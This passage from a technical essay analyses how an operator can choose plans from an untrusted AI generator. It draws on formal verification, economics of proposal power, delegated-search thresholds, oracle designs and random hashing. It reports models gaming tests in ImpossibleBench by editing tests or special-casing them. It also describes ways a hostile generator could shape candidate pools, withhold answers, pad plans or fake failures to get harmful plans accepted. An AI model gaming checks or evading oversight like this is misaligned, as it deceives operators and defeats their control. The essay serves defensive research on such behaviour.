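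Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. For these, the verifier had proved that they would finish running and avoid certain errors, but nothing general about their answers. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification, though this figure is a rough guide to quality because a postcondition written directly into the program can be just as meaningful. The missing postconditions also have an innocent explanation, since the example in the model's prompt had none.

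Even so, 92.6% of the attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and 77.4% passed a more demanding set. These results came mainly from the model's training and instructions, since the verifier would have accepted an enormous range of wrong programs. With a hostile generator, the operator couldn't rely on training or instructions, and would be guaranteed only what the verifier had checked.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system. It rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to a defined specification, and its Rust version verifies every component. On two sets of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11%) and 229 of 1,545 (15%) still failed hidden tests. These failures may have come from incomplete specifications, errors in the tests, or errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust. For the second set, they also checked the specifications of the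 1,316 programs that passed verification and gave the right answers, including whether each postcondition would reject known wrong answers. 535 of these programs (41%) passed every check.

Tests can therefore expose gaps in a specification as well as errors in a program. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports an example in which language models wrote the specifications and verifier hints for 110 Dafny programs. Two models working together succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts. Weak postconditions consistently made test cases fail, even when the program had passed verification. But tests constrain the generator only in the cases somebody thought to test.

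This freedom is harder to remove for plans. A specification for a sorting program can be strong because each input has one correct sorted list, and the generator has to find a way to compute it. When the output is the plan itself, a strong specification would have to single out one plan, and an operator who could write that specification would hardly need a generator. The operator could demand the best-scoring admissible plan, which might be unique, but that brings back the hard optimization of an imperfect score that random draws and thresholds were meant to avoid.

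Strength in Silva and colleagues' sense also covers only a program's outputs and the changes it makes to stored data. Two programs with identical outputs can differ in running time, electricity use, and how easily people can modify them later. A generator can use any of these differences to choose among programs that a strong specification treats as the same.

### What models do to pass a test

Language models have already exploited the gap between a check and the task it stands for. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from tasks in two existing programming benchmarks, altering the tests to contradict the written instructions. In some versions they changed one expected answer, for instance from 2 to 3. In others they kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any program that passed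 had violated the stated task.

Of the tasks, 103 were based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and 349 on SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software projects. Each task came in two versions, one with a single changed answer and one with contradictory tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer. More capable models generally passed more often, though newer Claude models passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

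Some models edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test or counted how often it had been called. In one case, GPT-5 had to make one value equal two different strings. It created a type of object that compares as equal to any string, so both tests passed.

The operator's choices made a large difference. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, only to 33%. Letting models see which tests had failed and try again raised the average rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. A verifier that returns detailed reasons for each rejection poses a similar risk, because the reasons help a generator find what the verifier will accept.

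Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but reduced performance on the original tasks. An operator can't hide a formal specification from a generator that has to prove its program meets it, but can hold back extra tests and run them after the proof, as Vempaty and colleagues did.

Letting the model abstain was the change most relevant to selection rules, because a system that requires an answer when no honest one can pass can get only dishonest ones. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

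These rates describe models from 2025, and the tasks were extreme because they left no honest way to pass. They show that a model may pass a check dishonestly when it has no other way to pass. Pool shaping also requires the generator to prefer options in its hidden target even when good ones are available outside it.

### Traits that pass through a filter

In the experiments on *subliminal learning*, first reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, the generator's output was skewed even though good options were plentiful. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A "teacher" model is instructed to love some animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers without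 seeing the instruction, and is then asked to name its favourite animal. In some conditions, the student names the teacher's animal far more often than it did before training.

The filter here acts as the verifier, and it checks only the format of each answer. If each answer consists of three numbers between 100 and 999, there are about 730 million possible answers, or about 29 bits of choice. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 answers per training set, so the filter left nearly 300,000 bits undetermined. The teacher did not need to plan anything, because its instruction changed which numbers it tended to produce, and the model trained on those numbers learned the difference.

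The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and learns a small correction to it. A setting called rank controls the size of the correction. The effect was usually strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model.

Subliminal learning also depended on the prompt. In one set of tests, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student's training prompt introduced the student as ChatGPT. Wolves appeared in 97.9% of the student's answers when the test prompt also introduced it as ChatGPT, but in 0.9% when the test prompt introduced it as Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their explanation may not cover every case, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in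 OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works.

The experiment is most relevant to a pool of plans when the selected plans later become training data. This would happen if a model were retrained on its own best outputs, as has been suggested for improving a quantilizer's source. Each output could pass inspection while the collection as a whole shifted the next model. The experiment doesn't show that a model can hide a useful aim in a single plan. It took thousands of examples to transmit a simple trait, a preference for wolves.

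### Narrow pools from honest generators

A generator can also produce a skewed pool unintentionally, because it tends to repeat itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of this repetition to *typicality bias*, human raters' systematic preference for familiar text. Developers train language models on these raters' judgements of which answers are better, so the models learn to give typical answers and their outputs become less varied.

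This matters for technical work as well as for jokes and stories. *PRISM* (2026), which reviews research on the problem, notes that models repeat the same solution patterns even on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, which limits the benefit of drawing more samples. Training on more solutions per problem may not help if the model still settles on one dominant approach. A pool of 100 plans may contain only minor variations on four designs, in which case a random draw chooses among just those four.

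A narrow generator concentrates harm without increasing the expected amount, unlike a hostile one. Suppose again that one admissible plan in 1,024 is harmful, and that an operator needs a plan every day for 100 days. With a varied and honest generator, the chance of at least one harmful plan is about 9%. If an honest generator instead always proposes the same plan, and that plan is no more likely to be harmful than any other, the chance of any harm falls to about 0.1%, but a harmful plan would be used on all 100 days. The expected number of harmful days is about 0.1 in both cases. The narrow generator is safer if one bad plan would be a disaster, and more dangerous if people can recover from occasional bad plans but not from a long run of them. A hostile generator can raise the expected number of harmful days to as much as 100.

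A habit may be worse than a random choice, because training rewards any habit that gets past the developers' checks, including bad ones. In *ImpossibleBench*, on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder strongly preferred to cheat by editing the tests, which they did in more than 79% of the cases where they passed. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. A strong habit is easier to block, though. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not block methods such as recognizing a specific test.

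*Verbalized Sampling* is a simple method for getting more variety out of one model without further training. The operator asks for several answers at once, with a probability for each, and then samples from the list according to those probabilities. For example, a prompt might ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plainer prompt that just asks for all the answers. It used simple questions and a coverage score that rises as a model finds more of the possible answers. With up to 100 answers per question, OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain prompt and 78% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B, a small open model, reached 92% with the plain prompt and 89% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Other wordings narrowed the gap, and for Llama 8B one version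 of Verbalized Sampling scored slightly higher than the plain prompt. Both prompts ask for a list, so these results don't rule out a gain over asking for one answer at a time. They suggest that much of any gain may come from requesting many answers together, and that the stated probabilities add little.

Relying on the probabilities is risky when the generator is untrusted, because it assigns them itself. A hostile generator can list nine harmless plans at 1% each and give 91% to the one it wants. An operator could ignore the probabilities and draw uniformly, but the generator would still have chosen which plans to list. Prompting for variety can correct a cooperative model's habits, but it gives a hostile model no reason to offer anything outside its target.

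### Testing for a hidden aim

To test pool shaping directly, experimenters would give a model an aim that the specification doesn't cover and ask it for a pool of candidates. They would verify every candidate, draw one at random and record whether it served the aim. They would also need to run the same model without the aim to distinguish a hostile pool from a narrow one. The weak specifications that Silva and colleagues collected would be convenient tasks, since each comes with two verified programs that give different outputs on a known input. The experimenters could make one of those outputs the hidden target.

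*ImpossibleBench* and the subliminal learning experiments each test only part of this. Combined with the results on weak specifications, they make it likely that a current model could fill a pool with programs serving a very simple aim, such as returning zero wherever the specification allows it. They are much weaker evidence about omission, where the model must leave out one kind of plan while keeping the rest of the pool ordinary. Experimenters could test for omission directly by comparing the pool with pools from the same model without the aim, since they would know which kind of plan should be there.

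## What economics and voting theory say about the power to propose

Economists and political scientists have studied proposers for decades, mostly in settings where everyone knows what the proposer wants. For example, an official may write a budget that voters can only pass or reject, or a company may decide which of several possible mergers to bring to a regulator. Models of these situations show how much a proposer can gain when someone else makes the final choice, and how much the chooser can limit that gain by announcing a rule in advance.

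### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

The usual starting point is the *setter model*, which Romer and Rosenthal introduced in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). An official, the setter, proposes a level of public spending, and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback outside the setter's control takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will accept.

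Suppose there is one voter, whose ideal budget is 50 and who dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is 20, which is 30 below the ideal. The voter likes any budget from 20 to 80 at least as much as the fallback, so the setter proposes 80 and the voter accepts. If rival proposers could make offers too, competition would push the budget towards 50.

If the voter's ideal is m and the fallback s is below it, the setter gets 2m − s. With an ideal of 50, a fallback of 40 gives the setter 60, and a fallback of zero gives 100, so a worse fallback lets the setter demand more. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, although a standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge in every case. They also warn that making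 government agencies justify their budgets from zero might raise spending on essential services, because it makes rejection more frightening.

For an AI system that proposes plans, the fallback is whatever happens when the operator abstains. An operator for whom abstaining would be disastrous is like the voter with a fallback of zero. A good backup policy, like the one Dalrymple planned for the Safeguarded AI programme, therefore covers emergencies and also improves every accepted plan. In the example, raising the fallback from 20 to 40 lowers the approved budget from 80 to 60, even though the fallback never takes effect.

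Asking for more options doesn't help the voter. Suppose the setter has to submit 100 budgets, from which the voter draws one at random. The setter can set every budget at 80 and vary only minor details, so the voter always gets 80. If the rules require the totals to differ by at least 0.01, the setter can submit every total from 79.01 to 80, and the average falls only to about 79.5. The draw can help only if something forces the setter to include options it would rather leave out.

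The setter model is deliberately simple, with one proposer, one vote and no uncertainty about what voters want. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, writes that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. A setter who had to guess the voter's ideal would have to ask for less or risk rejection.

Allowing more votes can leave voters worse off. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals, each adapted to the status quo left by earlier votes. Suppose three voters, A, B and C, have £30 each and decide by majority. The setter, who wants all the money, first proposes £31 each for A and B, nothing for C and £28 for the setter. A and B approve. The setter next proposes £32 for A, nothing for B and £1 for C, which A and C approve. A third proposal gives A nothing, B £1 and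 C £2. B and C approve it, and the setter ends up with £87 of the £90.

These voters look only one step ahead, but Ali and colleagues prove that even when voters anticipate later proposals, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. Their result needs a condition on preferences that holds for many problems, including dividing up money. A committee of overseers that decides by majority is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, but a single operator with fixed preferences is not, because each accepted change must be at least as good for the operator as the last.

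### What proposers gain in practice

Knight (2004), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, measured the value of proposal power in the US House of Representatives. The House set aside $5 billion for specific transport projects in 1991 and $8 billion in 1998. The transport committee drew up the list of projects, and no other member could propose a competing list. In 1998 one member got a vote on removing all the projects, but lost by 337 to 79.

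In 1991 the districts of committee members received about $55 million each on average, while other districts received $6 million. In 1998 the averages were $38 million and $14 million. Members who badly wanted roads may have been more likely to join the committee, but adjusting for each district's size, urban population, income and types of employment changed the gap only slightly. Committee members' districts received more even though everyone in the legislature could see where the money was going.

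Knight also compared these gaps with a bargaining model by Baron and Ferejohn, in which a proposer buys the votes of the cheapest majority and keeps the rest. In its simplest form, with 101 equally powerful and perfectly patient legislators, the proposer keeps just over half of the budget, 50 others get just under 1% each, and the remaining 50 get nothing. Adapted to the transport committee, the model predicted a gap of at least $57 million in 1991 and $20 million in 1998. The 1998 gap fits this prediction, but the 1991 gap of about $49 million is too small. In 1998, the committee also spread the money more widely than it had to, and 82% of districts received some.

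Knight mentions classroom experiments in which proposers also kept less than the theory predicts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that proposing is valuable more strongly than any exact figure for how valuable it is. People may hold back for reasons that an AI generator doesn't share, so an operator shouldn't count on similar restraint.

### Rejecting good options on purpose

The voter in the setter model accepts anything at least as good as the fallback. A voter who could commit in advance to rejecting every budget above 60 would do better, because the setter would then propose 60. But this promise is hard to keep, because if the setter proposes 70 anyway, the voter would rather accept it than fall back to 20.

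Economists call the chooser in such problems the *principal* and the proposer the *agent*. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), the principal announces which projects it will permit, and the agent then picks the permitted project it likes best. The principal can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available.

Merger control was the original motivation. Suppose a company could make either of two mergers. The first would raise its profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. The second would raise its profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 3, for a total gain of 8. A regulator who approves any merger with a positive total gain will get the first, because the company prefers it. If the regulator instead rejects any merger that harms consumers, the company has to propose the second, which raises the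 total gain from 6 to 8. But if only the first merger is possible, the stricter rule blocks it and the gain of 6 is lost.

In a 2008 version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the principal should forbid some projects it would benefit from. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and the agent may then propose a much better one.

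The rule should usually be stricter when the agent has more projects to choose from. In one of their examples, a project's value to the principal is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the agent has four projects on average, the principal should require a value of at least 0.5 from the kind of project the agent wants most. If the average is 36, the minimum rises to 0.9. By the same logic, an operator should set a higher threshold for a capable generator than for a weak one.

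Randomizing whether a proposal is accepted can help the principal. Armstrong and Vickers give an example with two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad for the principal. A good project is worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, and a bad one is worth 0.1 to the principal and 0.9 to the agent. If the principal permits both kinds, the agent proposes a bad project whenever it has one, and the principal's expected value is 0.325. Banning bad projects raises this to 0.75. If the principal instead accepts bad projects half the time, proposing one is worth an average of 0.45 to the agent, less than the 0.5 it would get from a good one. The agent therefore still proposes a good project whenever it has one, and the principal's expected value rises slightly, to about 0.76. This works only if the agent can't propose another project after a rejection.

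Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for rules that work when the principal has no idea which projects are likely. They measure a rule by its worst-case *regret*, the most the principal could lose compared with choosing its favourite available project. When values lie between 0 and 1, no deterministic rule can guarantee a regret below 1/2. If the agent can propose several projects and the principal can randomize, the best rule guarantees a regret of at most 1/4.

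In their example, one project is worth 1 to the agent and 1/2 to the principal, and another is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. If the agent proposes only the first, the principal accepts it with probability 1/2. If the agent proposes both, the principal chooses each with probability 1/2. The agent expects 1/2 either way, so it loses nothing by revealing the second project. The principal's regret is 1/4 whether or not the second project exists.

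These schemes work only if the principal can reject everything on the list. Guo and Shmaya point out that if the principal had to choose something, the agent would list only its favourite. The principal must also know what each project is worth to the agent, which an operator can't know if the generator's aim is hidden. Finally, the agent must not be able to invent projects. Armstrong and Vickers note that a company asked for several mergers could construct an artificial one, slightly worse for everybody, to pad the list. A generator asked for 100 plans could pad its list in the same way.

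### A threshold that secures half of the best

In the examples so far, the best rule depends on which options are available and what each party wants. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) shows that a simple threshold guarantees the principal a fixed share of the best result, whatever the agent wants.

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, an agent draws n options independently from a known distribution. Each option has a nonnegative value x for the principal and a value for the agent, which the principal needn't know. The principal announces a threshold θ and accepts any proposal whose x is at least θ. The agent sees all n options and proposes the one it likes best among those that qualify. If none qualifies, the principal gets zero. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that for a suitable θ, the principal's expected value is at least half of what it would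 be if the principal saw all n options and took the best.

The proof uses a result about gambling called a *prophet inequality*. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must take each one immediately or lose it. A prophet knows all the prizes in advance and takes the best. A gambler who accepts the first prize above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half as much as the prophet, in whatever order the prizes arrive.

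If the agent's n options are sorted from most to least liked, proposing its favourite acceptable option is the same as going down the list and stopping at the first one that reaches the threshold. The agent's preferences affect only the order, and the gambler's guarantee holds for any order, so it applies to the agent too.

The guarantee itself takes a few lines to derive. Choose θ so that the best of the n options reaches it exactly half the time, ignoring ties. Write (x − θ)⁺ for the amount by which x exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't. The best value can't exceed θ by more than all of these excesses added together, so

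E[best] ≤ θ + sum over all options of E[(x − θ)⁺].

With probability 1/2, at least one option qualifies and the principal gets at least θ, which contributes θ/2. Each option can also contribute its excess over θ. The agent has to propose an option if no other qualifies, and the others all fail with probability at least 1/2, independently of that option's own value. Each option therefore contributes at least half of its expected excess, which gives

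E[accepted] ≥ ½ × (θ + sum over all options of E[(x − θ)⁺]) ≥ ½ × E[best].

For example, suppose the agent draws two options whose values to the principal are uniform between 0 and 1, and always proposes the worst one that the principal will accept. With no threshold, the principal expects 1/3, the average of the lower value. With a threshold of 0.5, there are three cases:

| Options that qualify | Probability | Expected value if this happens | Contribution |
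|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Both | 1/4 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

The principal expects about 0.54, which is 81% of the 0.67 expected from the better of the two options, even though the agent works directly against the principal. The threshold used in the proof, about 0.71 here, gives only 0.42 because it is chosen to be safe for every distribution.

For some distributions, the principal gets barely half the average value of the best option. Suppose nearly every option is worth about 1, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the agent's sample includes an option worth 1,000, which the agent likes least. The best option is then worth about 2 on average. If the principal accepts ordinary options, the agent proposes one and the principal gets about 1. If the principal accepts only the rare option, it gets 1,000 one time in 1,000, which also averages about 1.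 Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that with a large sample no other rule does appreciably better here. An operator who uses a capable AI to find rare, excellent plans may be in a similar position.

The principal does better when its interests and the agent's are unrelated rather than opposed. If an option's value to the principal is independent of its value to the agent, and both vary continuously, a threshold secures at least 63% of the best option's value to the principal. If the principal can also see the option's value to the agent, a more complicated rule secures about 74.5% when n is large.

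To set the threshold, the principal needs to know n, the number of options the agent draws. With uniform values, the proof's threshold for 100 options is 0.993. If the agent draws only two, no option meets it 98.6% of the time. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent searched matters more than knowing what the agent gains.

### When the agent is an untrusted AI

Part of the protection doesn't depend on how the agent searches. If the operator can measure everything it cares about and keeps to its threshold, any plan it accepts is worth at least the threshold value. Computer-checked proofs come close to meeting this condition.

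The condition fails when the target is hidden. The operator sees a plan's score, which leaves out the harm done by plans in T. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and T contains one plan in 1,024, with the same spread of scores as the rest. The generator honestly draws n plans and proposes one from T whenever one meets the threshold. The chance that the operator accepts a plan from T is 4.8% with 100 draws and 99% with 10,000.

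The theorem still holds for the scores, so the operator would see nothing wrong. But it no longer guarantees anything about the plans' true value, because it assumes that no option is worse than choosing nothing. If each plan in T does hidden damage of 25 on the same scale, the expected damage with 100 draws is about 1.2, which is more than the highest possible score, so the operator would do better to reject everything.

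*Project selection with partially verifiable information* relaxes the requirement to observe true values. The agent instead reports what each project is worth to the principal, but can't overstate it. With two projects, the rule that maximizes the principal's expected profit always allows one and allows the other only if its reported profit reaches a cutoff. A plan in T violates even this weaker condition, since its score overstates its value to the operator.

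The other assumption is that the agent draws from a known distribution, which helps to set the threshold and also limits hidden harm. An agent restricted to n honest draws can return an option only if it was drawn, and the probability of that is at most n times the option's probability under the reference distribution D. The density ratio M is therefore at most n. With 100 draws, the agent can add at most 6.6 bits of selection, and the expected hidden harm is at most 100 times what it is under D.

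A generator that writes plans in T directly has no such limit, and counting its outputs doesn't reveal an equivalent n, because one output may come from an extensive search. Even if the score captures everything the operator cares about, the operator no longer has a distribution from which to calculate a threshold that secures half of the best. The generator can offer whichever plan suits it best among those that just meet the threshold, as the setter does by proposing 80.

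Some models don't require the principal to know the distribution of values in advance. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* studies a principal who starts without knowing how many solutions there are or how their values are distributed, and announces new acceptance rules over repeated rounds. An operator could use a similar approach to find a reasonable score threshold, but could not learn about harms that never affect the score. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) considers a decision maker who can't imagine all the possible projects. A regulator in this position can still use the best efficient procedure for approving mergers without describing in advance which ones it would approve. However, the basic model assumes that both sides know what each proposed project is worth to them.

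Kleinberg and Kleinberg also prove a version of their theorem in which both sides start with the same list of options. The agent can't construct new ones, and bears a cost to find out which are feasible. A suitable rule again secures at least half of what the principal could expect from searching the list alone, net of search costs. But the principal must know each option's value, investigation cost and chance of being feasible before the search begins.

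## Restricting which options the generator may return

Even when a generator can write plans in T directly, the operator can restrict which options it may return. If the rules permit only one option, and the generator can't influence which one, its aims can't affect the result.

### Asking for one particular answer

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2010) proposed a way to get a proof of a theorem from a hostile superintelligence. Asking for the proof outright is risky, because a valid proof may also contain a threat or a trick aimed at its readers. Instead, an automatic filter checks the proof and tells the operator only whether it is valid. The filter always reports after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, so the AI can't use the timing to send a message.

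The operator then reconstructs a proof from yes-or-no answers. The operator asks one copy of the AI to find a proof of length 1, the next to find a proof of length 2, and so on until a copy succeeds. The operator then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the answer is no, the proof must begin with 1. Repeating this for every bit yields the shortest proof and, among proofs of that length, the first in dictionary order.

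The AI can't falsely claim that a valid option meets the operator's restriction, because the filter requires a valid proof, but it can make it seem that none does by withholding the proof. Suppose the valid options are 0010, 0111 and 1100, and the AI wants the operator to end up with 1100. It only has to return nothing when the operator asks for an option beginning with 0.

Christiano hoped to prevent this with incentives. The operator would free any copy that produced a yes and destroy any that didn't, and each copy would care most about its own release. Commenters objected that the copies might coordinate, with some accepting destruction so that the final proof served them all. Christiano replied that an AI with a suitable goal would gain nothing from such a sacrifice, but he later conceded that he couldn't prove this and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at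 all."

The alternative is to require a proof of every "no" answer. This is much harder because proving a "no" means ruling out every possible example, while a single example is enough to prove a "yes". Christiano pointed out to a commenter that a hundred clever people might prove a famous conjecture in a hundred years and still be unable to show that their proof was the shortest. Nobody knows whether every "no" has a short proof in problems where every "yes" has one.

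This can be done for some problems. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies protocols in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier that a solution is the single canonical one. Even a malicious prover can't get the verifier to output a different solution, except with small probability. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives the example of matching up the points of two identical networks, where the canonical answer could be the matching that comes first in dictionary order. For problems that computers can already solve fairly quickly, it also develops protocols in which checking that an answer is canonical takes much less time than finding one.

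A *canonical form* also merges options that differ only in irrelevant detail. Suppose a plan lists ten maintenance jobs that crews can do in any order. The generator can write the list in about 3.6 million ways, which gives it nearly 22 bits of free choice. If a small trusted program sorts the jobs alphabetically, all those versions become one option. Someone has to be sure that the order is irrelevant, because if it determines which substation is unstaffed on Tuesday, sorting changes the plan.

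A unique answer can still be harmful. The shortest plan for the operator's computers might be short because it leaves out a password change. In Christiano's more drastic example, almost every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity. With a fixed order, asking again returns the same first admissible plan, whether or not it is in T. If the operator instead shuffles all the options, the first admissible plan amounts to a uniform draw, which lands in T one time in 1,024 in the running example. But proving that a plan comes first is no easier than with a fixed order.

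### Short answers from a fixed list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) restrict an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions, to a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. They call this a *low-bandwidth oracle*. If the operator lists 32 plans, the generator's answer carries at most five bits. The generator can make no plan more than 32 times as likely as a uniform draw from the list would, so its density ratio M is at most 32.

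*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats a warning from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle provides little guarantee of safety. The low-bandwidth design relies for protection on allowing only a small number of possible answers. This limit also makes the design less useful, because the generator can't contribute a plan that nobody had thought of.

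The operator could instead allow any message too short to do harm, but would have to estimate how short that is. Several short answers can also combine into a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an operator who considers any five-bit message safe and needs a ten-bit answer. Getting half of it from each of two oracles is dangerous if nobody can check the first half alone, because each oracle can supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the operator to check and reward each answer before asking for the next, and the AI to care only about its current reward. An operator can't assume that an untrusted generator meets the second requirement. If its aims span many questions, it can use 20 five-bit answers to send 100 bits.

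### Random constraints

Christiano's post also outlines a faster method, which adds random constraints until about one solution is left. He estimates that extracting a trillion-symbol proof this way would take about 80 questions. The constraints also help without the yes-or-no game, because they limit the generator's choice even if the operator can't prove that an option comes first.

The operator draws a random *hash function*, which turns each option into a string of m bits, and accepts only options whose hash is, say, all zeros. To build the function, the operator can first write every option as a string of bits of the same length. For each bit of the hash, the operator tosses a coin for every position in the string to decide whether to include the bit there, then adds up the included bits and the result of one extra coin toss. The hash bit is 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd.

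The extra toss gives every option an even total with probability 1/2. For any two different options, whether one total is even is also independent of whether the other is. The options differ in at least one position, where one has a 1 and the other a 0, so the toss that decides whether to include this position affects only one of the totals. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) give a computer-checked proof in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* that the same holds for any three different options.

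With m hash bits, each option qualifies with probability 2^−m. The generator can't return an option that doesn't qualify, so the probability Q(a) that it returns option a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ 2^−m for every option a.

Adding this up over the hidden target gives

chance of a plan from T ≤ |T|/2^m.

In the running example, T contains 2^10 of the 2^20 admissible plans. With m = 14, about 2^20/2^14 = 64 admissible plans qualify on average, and the chance that at least one of them is in T is at most 2^10/2^14, or 1/16. Without the hash, a hostile generator would always return a plan from T.

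A uniform draw gives each plan a probability of 1/2^20, so M is at most 2^20/2^14 = 64, the average number of admissible plans that qualify. The bound holds even if the generator has access to the hash function and can search every plan instantly. It fails if the generator can predict the hash function while it can still influence the specification or the format of the plans.

A longer hash gives more protection but may leave no plan at all:

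| Hash bits m | Average number of admissible plans left | Chance that any is in T | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 64 | at most 6.3% | at most 1.5% |
| 17 | 8 | at most 0.8% | at most 11% |
| 20 | 1 | at most 0.1% | at most 50% |

The last column follows from pairwise independence. Let X be the number of admissible plans left and μ its average. Pairwise independence gives E[X²] ≤ μ + μ², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives μ² ≤ E[X²] × P(X > 0), so the chance that no admissible plan is left is at most 1/(1 + μ).

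The hash removes good plans as readily as bad ones. The best of the million plans survives a 14-bit hash only once in 16,384 attempts. An honest generator that picks the best of 64 survivors will typically return a plan in the top 2% of admissible plans, which may be enough for scheduling a power grid but not for a problem with only a few good solutions.

### False failures and padding

The hash sometimes leaves no plans, so the generator needs a way to report failure. A hostile generator can abuse this by reporting failure until a hash function admits a plan from T. If the operator draws a new hash function after each failure, using r of them raises the bound on the probability of getting a plan from T to r/16. With 16 hash functions, the bound reaches 1 and offers no protection. If each function actually has a 1/16 chance of admitting a plan from T, the generator gets one within 16 draws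 about 64% of the time.

Repeated failures should make the operator suspicious. With m = 14, an honest generator fails at most one time in 65, and twice in a row at most one time in 4,225. An operator who gives up after two failures keeps the chance of T below 1/8 and rarely penalizes an honest generator. But this calculation requires knowing that about a million admissible plans exist. If there are only 10,000, an honest generator fails often, and the generator may be the only party with information about how many plans there are.

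The generator can defeat the hash by *padding* plans, without making any false reports. Suppose the plan format includes a ten-bit comment field that has no effect. Each plan then has 1,024 versions with separate hashes, so T grows from 2^10 to 2^20 entries. With m = 14, about 64 entries qualify, and the generator can almost always find one by trying different comments.

If every plan has the same room for comments, raising m to 24 restores the original odds. If only the plans in T have that room, no value of m will help, because T then has about a million versions and all the other plans together have about a million, so T makes up about half of the versions that qualify.

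The remedy is for a trusted program to remove the comments, sort anything whose order doesn't matter, and hash the resulting canonical form. This works well for a fixed table of switch settings, but less well for programs, because there are endless ways to write a program that does the same thing. No general procedure can tell whether two programs are equivalent, so a generator will usually find some padding that the trusted program doesn't remove.

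### Listing every option that qualifies

A stricter rule removes the generator's choice among the admissible options that pass the hash. The generator must list all of them and prove that there are no others. The operator then draws one from the list at random. If the list is empty, the generator must prove that no admissible option passes.

Suppose the operator uses 14 hash bits, keeps the list if it has between 32 and 96 plans, and otherwise repeats with a new hash function. In each round, a given plan passes the hash with probability 2^−14 and is then drawn with probability at most 1/32. Its chance of selection in that round is therefore at most 2^−19, twice its probability under a uniform draw from all the admissible plans. By Chebyshev's inequality, the list has an acceptable length with probability at least 15/16. Allowing for the repeated rounds, M is at most 2.13, and the chance of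 selecting a plan from T is at most 1 in 480. With the same hash but a free choice among the plans that pass, that chance could be 1 in 16.

The operator can also rank the list and draw from its best eight plans. This works like a quantilizer whose reference distribution is uniform over the admissible plans. M then rises to about 8.5, which keeps the chance of T below 1%.

The theory behind this mostly concerns *Boolean formulas*, which combine true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A solution is a choice of values that makes the formula true. Valiant and Vazirani, in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* (1986), showed that adding random constraints can reduce a formula with many solutions to one with a single solution. This has a reasonable chance of working even when the original number of solutions is unknown, though the chance shrinks as the number of variables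 grows.

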